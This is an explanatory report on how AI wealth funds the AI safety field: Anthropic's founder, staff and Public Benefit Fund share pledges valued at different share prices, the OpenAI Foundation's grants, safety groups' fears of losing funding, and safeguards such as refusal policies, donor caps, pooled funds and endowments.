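Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later that year. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the same letter as Tallinn and registered xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He later sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Altman claimed at the trial that Musk had felt he needed "total control" if they formed a for-profit company.

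Musk's grants paid for research by dozens of teams. His gifts to OpenAI helped create a leading developer that he couldn't control, and he responded by founding a competitor, xAI. In economic models of AI races, a new competitor usually makes the race more dangerous unless it is much more careful than the others. xAI broke its own limit on lying a week after publishing it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give

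Most of the money Anthropic's people have pledged is in shares they can't yet sell. The founders' shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price, according to Sataua, which made their 80% pledge worth nearly $80 billion. Within weeks the offer price had raised that to $112 billion. Besides matching its staff's pledges, the company has put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

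Canelakes gives dollar values for all three promises. Dividing each value by the share price used to calculate it gives a total of about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the promises' combined value by about $3 billion. The table compares their value at $120 a share, roughly the price in early December, with their value at $60.

| Promise | Shares (millions) | Value at $120 | Value at $60 | When most of the money could move |
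| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge | 1,350 | $162 billion | $81 billion | By November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $102 billion | $51 billion | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and company match | 800 | $96 billion | $48 billion | From spring 2027 |
| Total | 2,997 | $360 billion | $180 billion | |

The lost $180 billion would be more than 20 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. A fall of that size is plausible because the share price is so volatile. In the first three days of trading, it fell far enough from its opening level to cut the value of these promises by more than $70 billion.

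There is some reason to think the founders will keep their pledge. Jared Kaplan recalls discussing with Amodei, when both were doctoral students, which charitable causes could do the most good, according to Pollard. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, said that very rich people often give little at first, but he expected Anthropic's staff and founders to follow through eventually. He was speaking to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

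The Public Benefit Fund depends on the share price in a second way. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which Canelakes, citing TechCrunch, puts at the $83 offer price. The first increase would come at about $124.50, less than 4% above the share price of $120, and would be worth around $42 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) presents this as a way to devote more of the company to the public good as it grows. The arrangement also gives any charity that hopes for a grant a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow.

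Anthropic, a private company rather than a charity, owns the fund outright. American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year and publish its grants, but a company has neither duty. In October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). It has since promised more details in the coming months. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for political giving, but the company itself has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, twice what it had given by February.

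Safety groups may get little from the fund. Anthropic said it keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value, and it gave job losses from AI as its main example of what the fund might address. Its other recent commitments include $200 million for research and action on AI's effects on workers, $150 million for placing early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Anthropic's staff are more likely to fund groups that examine AI developers, since many employees know the people who run such groups.

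The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is in a similar position. After the 2025 restructuring it owned 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion on paper, and it promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society from AI's risks. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Don Howard, who runs a California foundation, calling an early $40.5 million round of grants, about 0.03% of the stake, "embarrassingly small". But a charity can't quickly sell a quarter of a private company, and giving away billions in a hurry would probably waste much of the money.

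### What recipients leave unsaid

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some groups privately supported *The MisAnthropic Statement* but didn't sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. He didn't name them. As an organiser of the statement, he had a reason to suggest that support went beyond the published list, and a group that disliked the wording might have cited fear as a polite excuse. The claim is still plausible because groups that test models need Anthropic's cooperation as well as donors' money. An anonymous survey of the groups he approached would show how many were afraid to sign and whom they feared.

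Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described a similar fear under their own names. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risk for relying on the narrow values of a small group. They wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They also said that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, fearing that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost them money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp admitted that they didn't know whether the fear was justified, but it could affect colleagues' advice without any funder making a threat.

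Effective altruists argued publicly about Anthropic's money in 2025, after Daniela Amodei played down her links with their movement in an interview with *Wired*. One participant warned that a movement hoping for billions from Anthropic had a conflict of interest. Its members might be easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, and outsiders would have reason to discount even their honest opinions. An Anthropic employee replied that much of the strongest opposition to the company came from people associated with effective altruism. Both were right, but people who comment under their own names risk much less than a director who has to pay 20 employees.

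Donors can also change the field without silencing anyone. If donors from Anthropic prefer groups whose work is compatible with the company's plans, those groups will grow, and groups that want to stop the company will stay small. A critic within effective altruism has proposed checking in five years whether Anthropic's wealth supplies more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and whether groups that call for binding limits have grown more slowly than the rest. Slower growth would be harder to interpret, since donors might think those groups were less effective.

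Some critics have kept their funding. Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would end Anthropic's business as it now exists. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, offered to match $1.6 million of donations to the institute. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, condemned Anthropic shortly before its flotation. Transformer printed a serious accusation against its main funder, Coefficient Giving. These cases show that donors with a stake in AI can tolerate criticism, but not that most will. It is too soon to know whether signing the November statement cost anyone a grant.

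Critics can also lose funding for other reasons. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, stopped supporting several fields, and Lightcone Infrastructure lost a major source of income. Lightcone is run by Oliver Habryka, who had criticised Anthropic's plan as depending on trust in its leaders. Moskovitz said the reasons for the withdrawal were his limited attention and the risk to his reputation, and no public evidence connects it to Anthropic. Lightcone survived on gifts from Tallinn and many smaller donors. A group with one dominant funder is vulnerable to any change in that funder's priorities, not only to a conflict over AI profits.

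### Pressure on the donors

Campaigners have put far less pressure on these donors than on the companies. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". No public evidence suggests that the accusation changed Coefficient Giving's decisions. It is also hard to prove, because a funder can reject a protest group over doubts about the group's tactics, and Moskovitz himself now wants Anthropic to slow down. Outsiders could better judge the accusation if Coefficient Giving published its reasons for rejecting such groups, or let a panel with no ties to AI companies reconsider the rejections.

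No substantial campaign seems to have pressed Tallinn, Moskovitz or Anthropic's founders to sell their shares, or to accept safety conditions for keeping them. Selling would put little pressure on Anthropic, but it would make the donor more independent, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares loses money if a group it funds persuades the government to stop Anthropic's next model.

The founders could sell most of their shares after the restrictions end without losing control of the company. Campaigners could therefore ask them to sell early and give the cash to funds they don't control. The founders would give up any later rise in the price, but the charities would no longer lose money if it fell.

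The clearest success is the OpenAI Foundation's continued control of OpenAI, which two attorneys general helped preserve. No official has comparable power over a private investor's gifts. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues the AI safety movement should diversify its funding before the new money arrives. The recipients can do this without a donor's permission.

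### Protecting the recipients

Some recipients already have rules about whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is stricter in practice. It has turned down donations for this reason. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier developers and, for now, from their employees. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large developers. When Transformer asked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees.

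Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the groups best suited for these reviews. A group that kept donated Anthropic shares would clearly have a financial interest. If it instead received the same amount in cash from 50 Anthropic engineers, it might not break the rule, even though it would have almost as much to lose by angering them.

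| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Readers mistaking a funded opinion for an independent one | Little, but the bias may remain |
| Refusal | Dependence on the company that the group judges | Money for staff and research |
| Limit on each donor's share | One donor being able to close the group | Slower growth |
| Pooled fund with an independent committee | Donors rewarding or punishing particular groups | Delay, and the committee's own blind spots |
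| Endowment | Fear of losing the next grant | A very large gift, and less outside scrutiny of the group |
| Public money | Dependence on AI wealth | Slow decisions and political pressure |

Refusing a donation is easiest for a group that other donors already admire. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many philanthropists, so it could afford to refuse donations from people at Anthropic. A small new evaluator might have to accept such donations or close.

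Limiting each donor's share of a group's budget can cost the group a lot of money. If a group raises $3 million from other sources and no donor may supply more than a quarter of its budget, its largest donor can give only $1 million, so the group would have to turn down $4 million of a $5 million offer. Open Philanthropy worried about supplying too much of a grantee's income, because the grantee might become accountable mainly to its funder. If several donors made their money at Anthropic, the group would also need to limit the share of its budget that comes from any one company's wealth.

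Pooled funds separate donors from recipients only if the donors give up control over the grants. Coefficient Giving invites donors who can give at least $250,000 to join its funds, and its own staff choose the grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several advisers assess the applicants separately, but Tallinn and the other donors have the final say. An independent committee can still share the donors' beliefs, especially in a field where funders, researchers and developers' staff have often worked together. It would help to include members who distrust AI companies and to have donors commit their money for several years, so that they can't withdraw it after a grant they dislike.

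An endowment gives a group more independence because it no longer needs anyone's approval for funding. To spend $5 million a year from returns of 4%, the group needs $125 million. Spending that sum over ten years would provide $12.5 million a year even without returns, which may be better if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away. The group should also sell donated shares promptly so that its budget doesn't depend on the company's success. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, which helps explain why it can criticise every developer.

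A promise of future grants is much less secure. Before it collapsed in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its founder's charitable fund had become a large supporter of AI safety. After the collapse, many groups lost money they were counting on, and the exchange's lawyers demanded some past grants back. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so gifts from donors who hold its shares are unlikely to end that way, but a fall in the share price could still leave groups unable to pay their staff.

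Public money would end safety researchers' dependence on AI wealth, provided governments didn't rely on company contributions, as Britain's Alignment Project partly does. It would also give officials influence over the researchers. America's defence department tried to punish Anthropic for restricting military uses of Claude, and a government could similarly cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrassed it. Groups with both public and private funders would be more likely to survive if either withdrew its support.
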